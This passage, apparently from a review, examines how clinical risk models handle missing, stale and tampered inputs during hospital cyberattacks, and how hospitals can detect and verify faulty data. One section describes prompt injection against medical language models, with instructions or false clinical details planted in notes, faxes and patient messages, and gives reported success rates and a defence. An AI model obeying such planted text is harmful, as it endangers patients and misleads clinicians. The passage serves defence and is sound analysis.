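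Tsvetanova and colleagues also examined pattern sub-models, in which developers fit a separate model for each combination of available inputs. The toy model would need four versions, and a model with 20 inputs would need more than a million. The version without lactate seems well suited to a lactate outage, but developers usually fit it to patients who had no lactate result, most of whom nobody was worried about. To prepare for an outage, they would have to include patients who did have a result and leave it out of the inputs, which is a step towards deliberately building a model for fewer inputs.

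### The bloodstream-infection study

Gao and colleagues tested these methods on 2012 and 2013 records from University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, covering 30,862 periods in which a patient had a central line (a tube into a large vein). The line led to a bloodstream infection in 970 of them. Each day, a model with 21 inputs estimated the chance of an infection in the next seven days. The team split the admissions at random 100 times, each time building the model on two-thirds and testing it on the rest.

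Missing-value indicators did best, with an average AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling gaps with the median or most common value reached 0.776, and regression imputation, which was usually the worst, reached 0.768. Combining indicators with a more elaborate method raised the best average only to 0.783. The indicators also took the least computing time.

These differences are small, and all come from one hospital operating normally. Each test group had the same doctors and ordering habits as the group used to build the model, so the indicators kept their meaning. Gao and colleagues warn that this may not last. One of their inputs was ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, which the hospital rarely ordered after 2017. They also had to exclude newborns, because that department kept its notes on paper until October 2013. During downtime, a hospital still has to treat patients whose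 records are on paper.

### Gaps in a patient's history

Some missing inputs don't leave an empty field in the record. A diagnosis is either listed or not, so if staff write one on paper during an outage and nobody enters it later, the software will treat the patient as not having the condition.

In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) studied a more common version of this problem, in which patients receive some of their care elsewhere. They linked the records of two hospital networks in Massachusetts to Medicare claims, which cover care from any provider. One network supplied 180,950 patients for building models and the other 103,061 for testing them. They then separated the fifth of patients whose records were likely to be most complete from the rest.

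The second network's own data contained only 28% of the heart attacks and strokes found in the records and claims combined for patients with less complete records, compared with 60% for the others. Models built and tested on patients with more complete records did much better. For death within a year, their AUROC was 0.849 against 0.743, and for a heart attack or stroke it was 0.802 against 0.659. Kar and colleagues tried five kinds of machine-learning model and concluded that using a different kind was unlikely to solve the problem.

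These figures don't measure the effect of an outage. The models with poor data had it from the start, whereas a hospital under attack usually has a model built on good records. Patients who always use the same network may also be easier to predict for other reasons.

The study's warning that incomplete records can inflate a model's measured performance applies more directly. When the team checked predictions of heart attack and stroke against the incomplete records alone, the weaker model's AUROC was 0.750. It fell to 0.659 when they added claims data, which revealed events the records had missed. A hospital that checks its model after an attack, while weeks of paper notes are still missing from the record, could get a similarly inflated result.

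### How old is too old?

How far a stale value can mislead depends on how long ago it was measured and on what it measures. Lactate can triple in a few hours, as it did for the invented patient, while blood group stays the same for life, apart from rare events such as a stem-cell transplant. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, can be steady for months in a healthy person but change within a day or two in someone who is acutely ill, so how long a result stays useful depends on the patient as well as on the test.

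Developers sometimes apply one limit on data age to many inputs. In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025) used data from Singapore General Hospital in which a surgical patient's heart rate and creatinine were the latest values from the 90 days before the operation. A two-month-old creatinine may be a fair guide for a planned operation, but a two-month-old heart rate is almost useless for judging the patient's current state. The shared limit probably did little harm in that study, where the model predicted how long the operation would take, but it would be dangerous in a sepsis alert.

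Giving each input an expiry time would stop the software from using an old value indefinitely. If a hospital set lactate results to expire after four hours, the 01:00 result would expire at 05:00, and at 08:00 the software would treat lactate as missing. But if it then substituted the average, the estimated risk would be 14%, or 7.6% with the indicator, and there would still be no alert. Expiry turns a stale input into a missing one, which is easier to notice, but the hospital still has to decide how the model should handle the missing value.

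Filling short gaps in wearable monitor readings does limited damage. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* removed stretches of data and checked whether filling them in changed the points that each vital sign contributes to an early-warning score. Points changed in 1–2% of simulations for heart rate and temperature, and in 2–8% for breathing rate and oxygen level. They went up about as often as down. Drawing a straight line across the gap changed the points less than carrying the last value forward, but it needs a reading from after the gap, which isn't available while the feed is down. The errors are also unlikely to balance out in a long outage, because the last value for a patient who is getting worse always comes from a time when they were better.

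A value's age is only as reliable as its timestamp. A blood result has several times attached to it, including when a nurse drew the blood, when the analyser measured it and when the number entered the record. These may be less than an hour apart in normal operation, but they can be days apart after downtime, when staff type paper records into the electronic record (back-entry).

The invented patient might have two lactate results on paper, 4.0 from 08:00 and 5.5 from noon. That evening, a clerk working from the top of the pile enters the noon result before the 08:00 one. If the software uses entry times, both results look fresh and lactate appears to be falling when it was rising. Using the time of the blood draw would solve this, but staff at Vermont did not always write it down.

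### Experiments that delete inputs

Researchers have tested how models cope with lost data by deliberately removing inputs, and many of the results are reassuring. Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, tested a model that estimates whether a patient leaving intensive care will need to return within 30 days. It uses eight series of measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, along with patient details, transfers, diagnosis codes and notes. When they deleted 30% of the sensor data at random, the AUROC fell only from 0.8258 to 0.8254. They credited the other inputs with protecting the model against sensor faults.

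Their own results suggest a simpler explanation: the model hardly used the sensors. A version without notes had an AUROC of 0.8251, which fell only to 0.8227 when the team removed all eight series, so removing 30% of that data could not do much harm. This is reassuring for readmission prediction, but it has little bearing on a sepsis alert, which depends on recent measurements.

The study's data may also have had gaps from the start. Its table of patients gives an average body temperature of 68.9 °F (about 20 °C) and an average oxygen saturation of 73%. These averages are implausible for intensive-care patients, and the medians are much closer to normal. Zeros stored in place of missing values would explain both low averages. If that is what happened, roughly a quarter of the readings were already missing before the team deleted any, and the experiment compared incomplete data with slightly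 less complete data.

Ruan and colleagues randomly corrupted 5% to 20% of the numbers and categories in their datasets. Their model, which also reads clinical notes, held up better than models without notes. But they left the notes intact, and an attack that takes down the health record would remove those too.

Random deletion differs from a lost feed in several ways, nearly all of which make the test easier. It leaves other readings close by. If each hourly reading has a 30% chance of being deleted, the chance of losing seven in a row is 0.3^7, or about 1 in 4,600, but a feed that is down from 02:00 to 08:00 loses all seven for every patient. Random deletion also leaves related tests in place. The early-warning score that Sim and colleagues studied uses 11 laboratory results. With 30% random deletion, a patient would lose all 11 about once in 560,000 cases, but when the laboratory feed fails,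 every patient loses all 11 at once.

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of model on nine medical datasets, removing either stretches of time within each signal or entire signals. Losing entire signals reduced performance more on seven of the nine datasets. On an intensive care dataset with four inputs, including scans and text, giving each input a 50% chance of being removed lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, depending on the type of model. Blanking out half of each time series lowered it by only about 0.01.

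Zheng and colleagues also used a generative model to reconstruct missing parts of heart tracings. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.038 when part of a lead's signal was missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when a whole lead was missing. The method worked on each lead separately, so it had no data on which to base its reconstruction of an absent lead.

Even these tests are milder than an attack. The models had trained on data with the same proportion of gaps as the test data, each patient lost a different set of inputs, and at least one input always remained. Zheng and colleagues leave failures that remove several related inputs together to future work. In *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026) modelled their gaps on real ones in intensive care, which often come from disconnected sensors and interruptions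 to work. They stress that conclusions about imputation depend on the chosen pattern of gaps.

The choice of performance measure can also hide the harm from missing inputs. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports results for several models as the share of missing inputs rose from 56% to 90%. The AUROC of one model, RedCore, fell only from 0.917 to 0.910, while its area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms, fell from 0.672 to 0.624.

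AUROC also depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether anyone reaches the alert threshold. Suppose the toy model fills in a lactate of 1.5 for every patient. It then gives patients with a fast heart rate a risk of 14% and everyone else 6%. If a fast heart rate goes with sepsis, the AUROC is still better than chance (above 0.5). But nobody can reach the 20% alert threshold, so the alert will not fire until the feed returns.

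Another part of the Keimyung study comes closest to testing the loss of a laboratory feed. Sim and colleagues removed every laboratory result and the oxygen saturation from all patients, leaving age and five vital signs. The AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.896, still well above the 0.797 of the National Early Warning Score, a standard bedside score. So a model with good vital signs can rank patients nearly as well without laboratory results, which is evidence against switching such a model off as soon as the laboratory feed fails.

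The study does not show how many alerts the hospital would lose. The software replaced every missing result with a normal one, which would tend to lower the scores of patients whose real results were abnormal, and the alert threshold stayed the same. The vital signs also came from ordinary days, when nurses had a working record to chart in. A more realistic simulation of an attack would cut the laboratory feed at the same moment for every patient in a past dataset, keep using the old values as they became out of date, and count how many alerts no longer fired at the usual threshold.

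## Tampered inputs

Software can recognise a missing input by its blank field and a stale one by its timestamp, but a tampered input may pass both checks because it can be a recent number in the right field. Security specialists distinguish a loss of availability, when people cannot access their data, from a loss of integrity, when the data no longer match what the source recorded. Staff usually notice an outage at once, as *Enhancing the resilience of remote patient monitoring and hospital-at-home systems* points out, whereas undetected manipulation can lead to wrong clinical decisions and long-term harm.

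Data can also lose integrity by accident, particularly when a hospital restores its systems. Relias Media's *Ransomware Attack Can Affect Hospitals Nearby, Create Havoc* warns that decryption tools do not always work and that backups sometimes fail to finish, so a hospital may have faulty records whether or not it pays the ransom. Other hospitals that treat the same patients may then receive those records. Straw and colleagues describe cancer patients who were partway through radiotherapy when hospitals lost the data on their earlier doses. If a restored record left out the last few doses, it would look like a complete record of a shorter course. The same review cites laboratory staff who saw more specimens with wrong names and case numbers during an attack. Even if an analyser measures such a sample perfectly, the result will be wrong for the patient whose record receives it.

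A false lactate of 1.2 mmol/L lowers a model's risk estimate by the same amount whether an intruder or a faulty backup introduced it, but the cause affects how easily people can find the error. Accidental errors tend to cluster around a restoration or a particular workaround, and comparing the data with a second copy will often reveal them. Tampering can be harder to find because an intruder can choose which patient and which value to change, and may change the second copy as well.

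### What attackers are known to have done

The harms that Straw and colleagues describe come from lost systems, lost or stolen data, and mistakes by staff working without their usual tools. Their review describes no case in which a ransomware attacker changed a laboratory result, a drug dose or a scan. Antoniuk (2026) reports a recent case that fits this pattern in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*. After the suspected attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe in November 2026, doctors postponed surgery, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper. A breach notice that mentions "altered" files does not show that anyone changed a clinical value, because encryption itself alters a file.

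The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that tampering is rare. A hospital that finds a wrong value after an attack will probably blame a typing error, which is far more common, and a false value that looks reasonable may go unnoticed.

A better reason to think that ransomware gangs seldom tamper with clinical values is that they have little to gain from it. A gang gets paid because the hospital knows what it has lost, so secretly changing a potassium result earns nothing. A gang could claim to have changed some records to add pressure, but that threat would work almost as well if it were false. The researchers who gave the best-known demonstration of altered test results thought such attacks were more likely to target heads of state and celebrities than the general public, or to be used by a nation-state to cripple medical infrastructure.

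### Demonstrations with test results and scans

UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes that demonstration. Christian Dameff, Jeffrey Tully and the computer scientist Maxwell Bland built a test network of laboratory devices, computers and servers, ran blood and urine tests, and changed the results before they reached the medical record. In one case, they changed normal results to those of a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Doctors would treat it with an insulin drip, which could put a healthy person in a coma or kill them. In another, they changed a normal potassium level to an extremely low one, and the potassium infusion that doctors would give in response could be fatal.

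The team did not run the demonstration in a working hospital, so it shows that such changes were possible but not how often a real intruder could make them. It relied on test results being sent as plain-text HL7 messages over networks that did not check who had sent them, a weakness that was common at the time. Some hospitals have presumably fixed this since.

Both forgeries made a healthy patient look ill. If a patient seems well but has a shocking result, a doctor may repeat the test before treating. A forgery that makes an ill patient look healthy is less likely to prompt a second test, and it is the kind that would stop a sepsis alert from firing.

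*Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare*, a 2021 review, reports successful tampering with medical equipment, fitness trackers and implantable devices. It also notes that changing the timestamps on data can make a system misjudge the order of events. In a clinical model's data, a false timestamp could make an old lactate result look new, so an expiry rule would not remove it.

Research suggests that people are poor at recognising fake scans. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested four radiologists with 4 to 20 years' experience. The team used general-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google to create chest X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The radiologists viewed these one at a time, mixed with 320 real X-rays, and judged whether each was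 real. They correctly identified 45% of the fakes and 92.4% of the real X-rays.

Half of the fakes resemble tampering more closely, because the generator made them by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray of another person. The radiologists caught 34% of these, compared with 56% of those made from a written description alone. They did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, but by then they knew that one of the two was fake, which a radiologist wouldn't know in ordinary work.

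A hospital would gain little even by asking its radiologists to look for fakes. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is fake and the radiologists perform as they did in the study. Out of 100,000 scans, they would flag 45 of the 100 fakes and about 7,600 real ones, so only about one flagged scan in 170 would be fake. Checking every flagged scan would also take time, and *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* notes that expert verification of suspect images is already slow enough to strain busy hospitals.

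Software may be somewhat better than people at detecting manipulated images. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 experts judged whether laboratory research images were genuine and were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The best commercial detector had an AUROC of 0.790. The images showed proteins and experimental tumours, so these results may not apply to hospital scans.

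An imaging AI's published accuracy measures how well it reads genuine scans, so it doesn't show how reliable the AI's findings are when a scan has been tampered with. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes between a model that misreads a real image and an image that is synthetic. If a synthetic image shows a tumour, an excellent model would read the image correctly and report a tumour that the patient does not have.

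### Instructions hidden in clinical text

Language models have a further weakness, because their instructions and their data both arrive as text. A hospital's software might send a model a request to summarise a patient's notes, followed by the notes. If one of the notes contains a command, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that prompt injection can result from ordinary data tampering, so an intruder who can write to the record may also be able to steer any language model that reads it.

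An attacker may not need to break in. The *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, warns that hospitals routinely take in faxes, outside records and messages from patients, any of which could contain hidden instructions. *MPIB* (2026), a set of tests for medical language models, separates commands that a user types from commands planted in documents the model consults, such as a fake update to a treatment guideline. In the planted-document tests, the attacker has no control over the clinician's question, as when a doctor asks an honest question about a record that someone has altered.

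*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) summarises experiments on these attacks. Instructions hidden in images succeeded in up to 64% of attempts. When researchers planted invented clinical details in the text, without any commands, models elaborated on the false information in 50% to 82% of cases. The planted details are probably harder for a hospital to defend against, because a filter that looks for commands would not catch a false allergy or an invented heart attack.

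*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) reports that existing defences miss injected text that reads like normal clinical writing, but that a model which has followed such text will usually reject it if asked to check it against the patient's findings. The paper's defence separates findings from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations, and keeps only the judgments that the findings support. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this cut the attackers' success rate to between 4% and 7% without reducing accuracy on unattacked questions.

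The method relies on the findings being true. If an intruder writes "start no antibiotics" into the notes of a patient with a lactate of 4.0, the check has a good chance of rejecting it. But if the intruder also changes the lactate to 1.2, the false advice is consistent with the altered finding. Hospitals that use language models still have to protect the underlying data.

### Why plausible values pass the usual checks

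Checks against the normal range and the patient's last result catch misplaced decimal points and faulty equipment. The invented patient, whose true lactate at 08:00 is 4.0, shows what happens when someone chooses the false value carefully. The risks come from the same toy model as before, which sends an alert at a risk of 20%.

| Lactate received at 08:00 | Normal range (up to 2.0) | Compared with 1.2 at 01:00 | Risk | Alert? |
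|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, genuine | Flagged | Flagged | 55% | Yes |
| 40, crude forgery | Flagged | Flagged | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| 1.4, plausible forgery | Accepted | Accepted | 13% | No |

Both checks flag the genuine result and accept the plausible forgery. Unusual values are common in deteriorating patients, so a rule that discards them will remove true readings from the patients who most need the alert, and tighter limits would discard more of them. Statistical checks that compare several inputs at once may flag a normal lactate alongside a fast heart rate, but the two do occur together in real patients, and an intruder can change related values to match.

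### The argument for distrusting every input

Some security advice implies that a hospital should trust nothing after an intrusion. AMC PSO's *Cybersecurity and Recovery* (2023) tells hospitals to "initially assume that full compromise of systems has occurred." The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists compromised real-time data feeds as a type of AI incident, warns that the effects may be delayed and subtle, and recommends taking the affected AI out of clinical use immediately. By this reasoning, a model should treat all its inputs as suspect until someone has verified them, because intruders had access to the data, changes are hard to see, and a wrong value can seriously harm a patient.

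The claim about access is strongest on the first day, when nobody knows how far the intruders got. It weakens as investigators trace the intruders' route, because hospitals often shut down systems that no intruder reached, as many in England did during WannaCry. But the period under suspicion can also grow. Antoniuk reports that investigators in Guadeloupe were examining whether the hackers had entered through an IT supplier reportedly compromised several months earlier. If intruders have had access for months, the backups from those months are suspect too.

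Tampering is hard to detect when the changes are few and plausible, as the experiments with scans suggest. Large-scale tampering would be easier to notice, because nurses would find patients whose condition did not fit their results and the laboratory's copies would not match. Inputs also differ in how easily staff can check them, since a nurse can count a pulse in a minute but nobody can repeat last year's scan.

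The 2018 demonstration gives two examples of false results that could kill a patient, but many false values would cause no harm. In the toy model, lowering the invented patient's lactate from 4.0 to 3.6 reduces the predicted risk from 55% to 47%, and the alert still fires.

Discarding sound data can also do harm, since lost information may account for some of the extra deaths that Neprash and colleagues found during attacks. A hospital that threw out every allergy list and previous result because an intruder might have changed them would make that loss of information worse.

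A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that a value is false, T the harm expected from relying on it if it is false, and L the harm expected from doing without it. Relying on the value has an expected harm of p × T, and discarding it has an expected harm of L. Discarding is better when

p > L / T

Suppose a false lactate result would do 100 times as much harm as a short wait for a new blood test. The hospital should then discard the old result if the chance that it is false exceeds 1%. Staff cannot easily replace an unconscious patient's allergy list, so a false entry might do only four times as much harm as having no list. The hospital should then keep using the list unless the chance of a false entry exceeds 25%. These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the probability of false data in any real attack. Still, the examples suggest that a blanket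 rule is wrong, and that staff should replace whatever they can quickly measure again and keep the rest with a warning attached.

There is a reason to be stricter with a model than with a doctor. A doctor who sees a doubtful lactate result can examine the patient and give the number less weight, while most risk models either use a number in full or don't use it at all. Suspending a model's access to a feed also disrupts care less than hiding the data from everyone, because clinicians can still read the results. So a hospital could reasonably stop the model on the first day, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends, without treating the whole record as worthless.

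### Ways to protect and verify data

A digital signature is a code that lets software detect changes to a message. The sending system calculates the code from the message using a secret key, and the receiving system checks the code against the message using the matching public key. If someone changes a lactate from 4.0 to 1.2 in transit, the check fails and the model can reject the result. Signatures would have exposed the changes in the 2018 demonstration, provided the intruder did not have the secret key.

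A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. If an intruder controls the laboratory system that signs the results, a false result will carry a valid signature. So will a correct measurement of blood from a mislabelled tube, even without an intruder. An intruder could also delete a signed result or resend an old one unnoticed, unless the messages carry times and serial numbers that the receiving system checks. Results that staff copy from paper after an outage have no signature from the analyser.

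Signatures work best alongside ordinary network security. UC San Diego reports that the demonstration's team recommended using passwords and firewalls and allowing each device to communicate with only one server. The team also favoured FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data that allows encryption. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but neither encryption nor a signature protects against a compromised sender.

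A provenance record lists where a value came from, who has changed it and when. It could reveal a lactate result that matches no laboratory test, or an edit made at 03:00 from an administrator's account. Wang and colleagues call for similar tracking of medical images. An intruder with enough access can rewrite the record too, so the hospital needs a copy that its ordinary administrators cannot change. If the intruder uses a nurse's stolen password, the entry will look normal even in an intact record.

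Staff can also compare the record with the source device, since many analysers and scanners store recent results. At the University of Vermont, the analysers kept working during the attack. A difference between the device and the record suggests that the data changed between the two. This comparison cannot detect tampering with the device itself, and it is impossible once the device has deleted the results.

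Checking a sample can put a limit on how widespread the problem is. If staff compare 300 randomly chosen results with the analyser and find no differences, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the results in the record differ. (When no differences are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.) This would be useful evidence about p after a botched restoration, but little help in detecting an intruder who had changed one particular patient's results.

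Software offers little proven help with recovery after an attack. *Mapping Machine Learning–Driven Cybersecurity Solutions in Health Care* (Rajput, Zuberi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, none of which dealt with recovery and only one of which showed a system in real use. AMC PSO suggests a dedicated team to clear systems of malware before anyone uses them again, but those systems can still hold false data, so hospitals also need somebody to check the clinical data. AMC PSO also advises hospitals to decide in advance which lost data to reconstruct first, such as medication lists or laboratory results, and the same priorities could help that person decide what to verify first.

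Repeating the measurement is the most direct check, and it works however the false value got into the record, as long as the new result arrives by a separate route. For the invented patient, a nurse could take fresh blood at 08:30 and the laboratory could telephone the lactate result. If it is 4.1 while the record still shows 1.4 from half an hour earlier, the doctor should act on the new result and the hospital should check other results from the same feed. The difference would not prove tampering, because lactate can change quickly and somebody may have mixed up the first tube. Repeat tests take staff and laboratory time, which are scarce during an outage, so they make most sense when the result would change what the doctor does next.

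## Detecting that the inputs are unsound

A hospital under attack cannot repeat every test, so it needs automatic checks that show which inputs to doubt. The simplest checks test whether data are arriving and whether each value is possible. Others look for dataset shift, a difference between live data and the data used to build the model.

### Dataset shift

Let X be a patient's inputs and Y the outcome the model predicts, such as sepsis. Their joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. Dataset shift means that this distribution is no longer the same in live use:

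P_build(X, Y) ≠ P_live(X, Y)

Corbin and colleagues list three main kinds of dataset shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the same inputs still imply the same risk, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, changing P(Y), as with strokes at the two San Diego emergency departments. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same inputs imply a different risk. For example, a missing lactate result implies a different risk during a laboratory outage than it does at other times.

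Any of these can result from a change in the patients or in how the hospital measures them. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that a model built on one laboratory method may perform worse with another, even if the test has the same name and unit. A hospital that sends its samples to an outside laboratory during an outage could have this problem as soon as results start arriving again.

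The right response to a change in the inputs depends on its cause. If the patients have changed, the data are accurate and the model may need a new threshold. If a feed has failed, adjusting the model would fit it to faulty data. A cyberattack usually causes both at once, because ambulances take patients elsewhere while the feeds are failing.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic showed that a change in patients can increase a model's alerts without any fault in the feeds. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) reports alert counts from the Epic Sepsis Model. Three weeks after their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before that case, but 43% more alerts a day (1,363 against 953). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

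Cancelled operations explain part of that rise, because they removed patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. But even if none of the absent patients would have set one off, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 of 6,634). Sicker patients, or a model poorly suited to COVID-19, must account for the rest. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, gave both explanations in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts.

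Hospitals under cyberattack also cancel operations, as Hillel Yaffe did, but losing data can offset the resulting rise in the share of patients with an alert. Suppose cancellations raise that share from 9% to 14%, and missing laboratory results then suppress a third of the alerts. The share falls back to about 9%, and anyone watching only that figure would see nothing unusual.

Comparing inputs that reach the model by separate routes can help identify why the data have shifted. If patients' ages and reasons for admission look the same as last month but their laboratory values have changed, a fault in the laboratory feed is more likely than a change in the patients. Counting the sample tubes in the laboratory is a better test because the count does not depend on the health record.

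### A timeout for a silent feed

The most basic check measures how long a feed has been silent and raises an alarm when chance no longer explains the silence. Suppose laboratory results arrive at random, at an average rate of r an hour. The probability of no result for t hours is then e^(−rt). To find the silence that chance would produce after only one result in 10,000, set this equal to 1/10,000, which gives

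t = ln(10,000) / r ≈ 9.21 / r

The limit is about 4.6 minutes during the day, when 120 results arrive each hour, and about 46 minutes at night, when 12 arrive. The hypothetical patient's laboratory feed stopped at 02:00, so the night limit would have triggered an alarm at about 02:46, more than five hours before the missed lactate of 4.0.

A single limit for the whole day would cause too many false alarms at night. If day and night each last 12 hours, the average rate is 66 results an hour and the formula gives a limit of 8.4 minutes. Nearly one in five gaps at night would exceed that, causing about 27 false alarms a night.

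With a threshold of one in 10,000, chance alone would still set off an alarm about every six days, because the feed delivers 1,584 results in 24 hours. To reduce that to one false alarm a year, the hospital would have to wait 6.6 minutes by day and 66 minutes by night before raising an alarm. The two extra minutes by day are clearly worth it, but the extra 20 at night are harder to judge.

Laboratories process samples in batches, and one tube of blood can produce a dozen numbers, so results arrive in clusters rather than at random. Suppose the 120 results in a daytime hour arrive as ten batches of 12. If the batches arrive at random, 46% of the gaps between them will exceed the 4.6-minute limit, and the hospital will get more than four false alarms an hour. The right limit for ten random batches an hour is 55 minutes. Real batches follow ward rounds and porters' shifts, so their timing is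 not random either.

A hospital has to set its limits from its own history, by measuring the gaps at the same hour on the same kind of day over several months. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) similarly estimated how many alerts to expect each day from the long-term trend and whether it was a weekend.

Very rare gaps are hard to estimate from past data. If one batch an hour arrives at night, it takes more than two years to observe 10,000 night-time gaps. The laboratory system could instead send a test message every minute, even when it has no results to report. Few harmless events would stop those messages, so the alarm could sound after a few minutes without one, even on the quietest night.

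Timeouts only detect a feed that has stopped completely. If one of ten analysers loses its connection, the other nine keep sending results, so the timeout doesn't trigger. A restored system that releases a backlog of old results will look busier than usual, although none of those results describes the patient's current condition.

Counting a model's predictions is a related check. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Hospital software calls the model about 80,000 times a day, so a day with no calls points to a fault in the data or the software. The team published a sample of 14 problems from 2019 to 2023. Most were interruptions to databases or connections, including an unannounced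 server reboot and a nightly database update that delayed the morning scores.

### Complete, recent and in range

The next checks examine individual values. A range check would catch the D-dimer result in the wrong unit, and an expiry time would catch the invented patient's old lactate result.

Missing data is harder to detect because many blanks are normal. The software can compare results with orders. If a clinician ordered a lactate test three hours ago and the laboratory normally takes one hour, the result is overdue, but if nobody ordered the test, the blank is expected. This check stops working when clinicians start ordering on paper.

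Even without an outage, models may receive fewer inputs in live use than their developers expected. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models for five weeks in early 2023 without showing clinicians the output. Each model predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC than in tests on past data, by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium). The paper suggests several possible reasons, including changes in the data over time, values that were in the research database but not available live, and imperfect matching between the two sources.

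Accuracy rose with the number of inputs available, and Corbin and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how many may be missing. A silent trial also shows how much data is missing on a normal day. Without that baseline, a monitor that compares live data with the research database could raise alarms from its first day.

A value can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert recommended drugs such as aspirin for patients with heart disease who were not taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify those drugs. According to Wright and colleagues, a database fault after a server reboot made the service report that there were none, so the alert fired for every patient with heart disease, including those already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, instead of the expected 24,751.

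The service was running and its replies were in the right format, so neither a timeout nor a check for blanks would have revealed the fault. Restarting a hospital's servers after an attack could easily cause similar failures.

### Shifts across the population

Some faults are visible only across many patients. A common measure of such shifts is the population stability index (PSI). The software divides an input's values into groups and compares each group's share of patients now, a, with its share in the reference data, b:

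PSI = the sum over all groups of (a − b) × ln(a / b)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. Suppose 20% of patients usually have a recent lactate result and an outage reduces that to 2%. If patients are divided into those with a result and those without one, the index is 0.45, which would raise an alarm. The index can still miss the loss of a rare but important test. At the South Korean hospital where only 1.3% of admissions had a lactate result, a fall to 0.1% would give an index of 0.03 and no alarm.

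*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest thing to a field test of this method. A team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas ran a model on live data for 77 days without showing staff its output. The model estimated which cancer patients would visit the emergency department within 30 days. Every week, the team reviewed the number of predictions, the average predicted risk and the PSI.

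In the weeks of 16 and 23 May 2022, the number of predictions and the average predicted risk fell sharply, while the PSI spiked. Investigators traced the change to outages in the feeds from the health record. The model had kept making predictions from incomplete data, and its software coded missing inputs as zero. Those zeros may explain the lower average risk, though the patients who still received predictions may also have differed from the usual patients.

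George and colleagues concluded that they would probably have missed the problem if they had monitored only the model's accuracy, which they could not calculate until 30 days after each prediction. This ordinary outage, which involved no attack, is direct evidence that a clinical model can keep producing scores after it loses data, and that simple statistics can reveal the loss. A weekly review was reasonable for a 30-day forecast but would be far too slow for a sepsis alert.

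The number of alerts is another simple statistic to monitor, but it reveals faults more slowly than the feed itself. If a sepsis model sends ten alerts a day at random times, the timeout formula requires 22 hours without an alert before an alarm.

Population checks work better for slow changes. The Control Tower team noticed a gradual fall in troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Faust and colleagues explain that the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, which the model did not recognise. Doctors were still ordering troponin and the results were still reaching the record, so a feed timeout would not have detected the problem.

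### Patients unlike the training data

The last layer of checks asks whether one patient's combination of inputs is unusual compared with the patients in the training data. COMPOSER, a sepsis model that withholds its prediction for unfamiliar patients, relies on this kind of check. A simple version measures distance from the average patient. Let h be the heart rate and k the lactate, each counted in standard deviations from its average, and let c be the correlation between them. The squared distance is

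D² = (h² − 2chk + k²) / (1 − c²)

Suppose the average lactate is 1.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation between lactate and heart rate is 0.4, and the invented patient's heart rate is two standard deviations above average. If both inputs follow a bell curve, only 1% of patients have a D² above 9.2.

| Lactate the model uses at 08:00 | D² | Flagged as unusual? |
|---|---|---|
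| True result, 4.0 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Stale result, 1.2 | 5.6 | No |
| Average, 1.5 | 4.8 | No |

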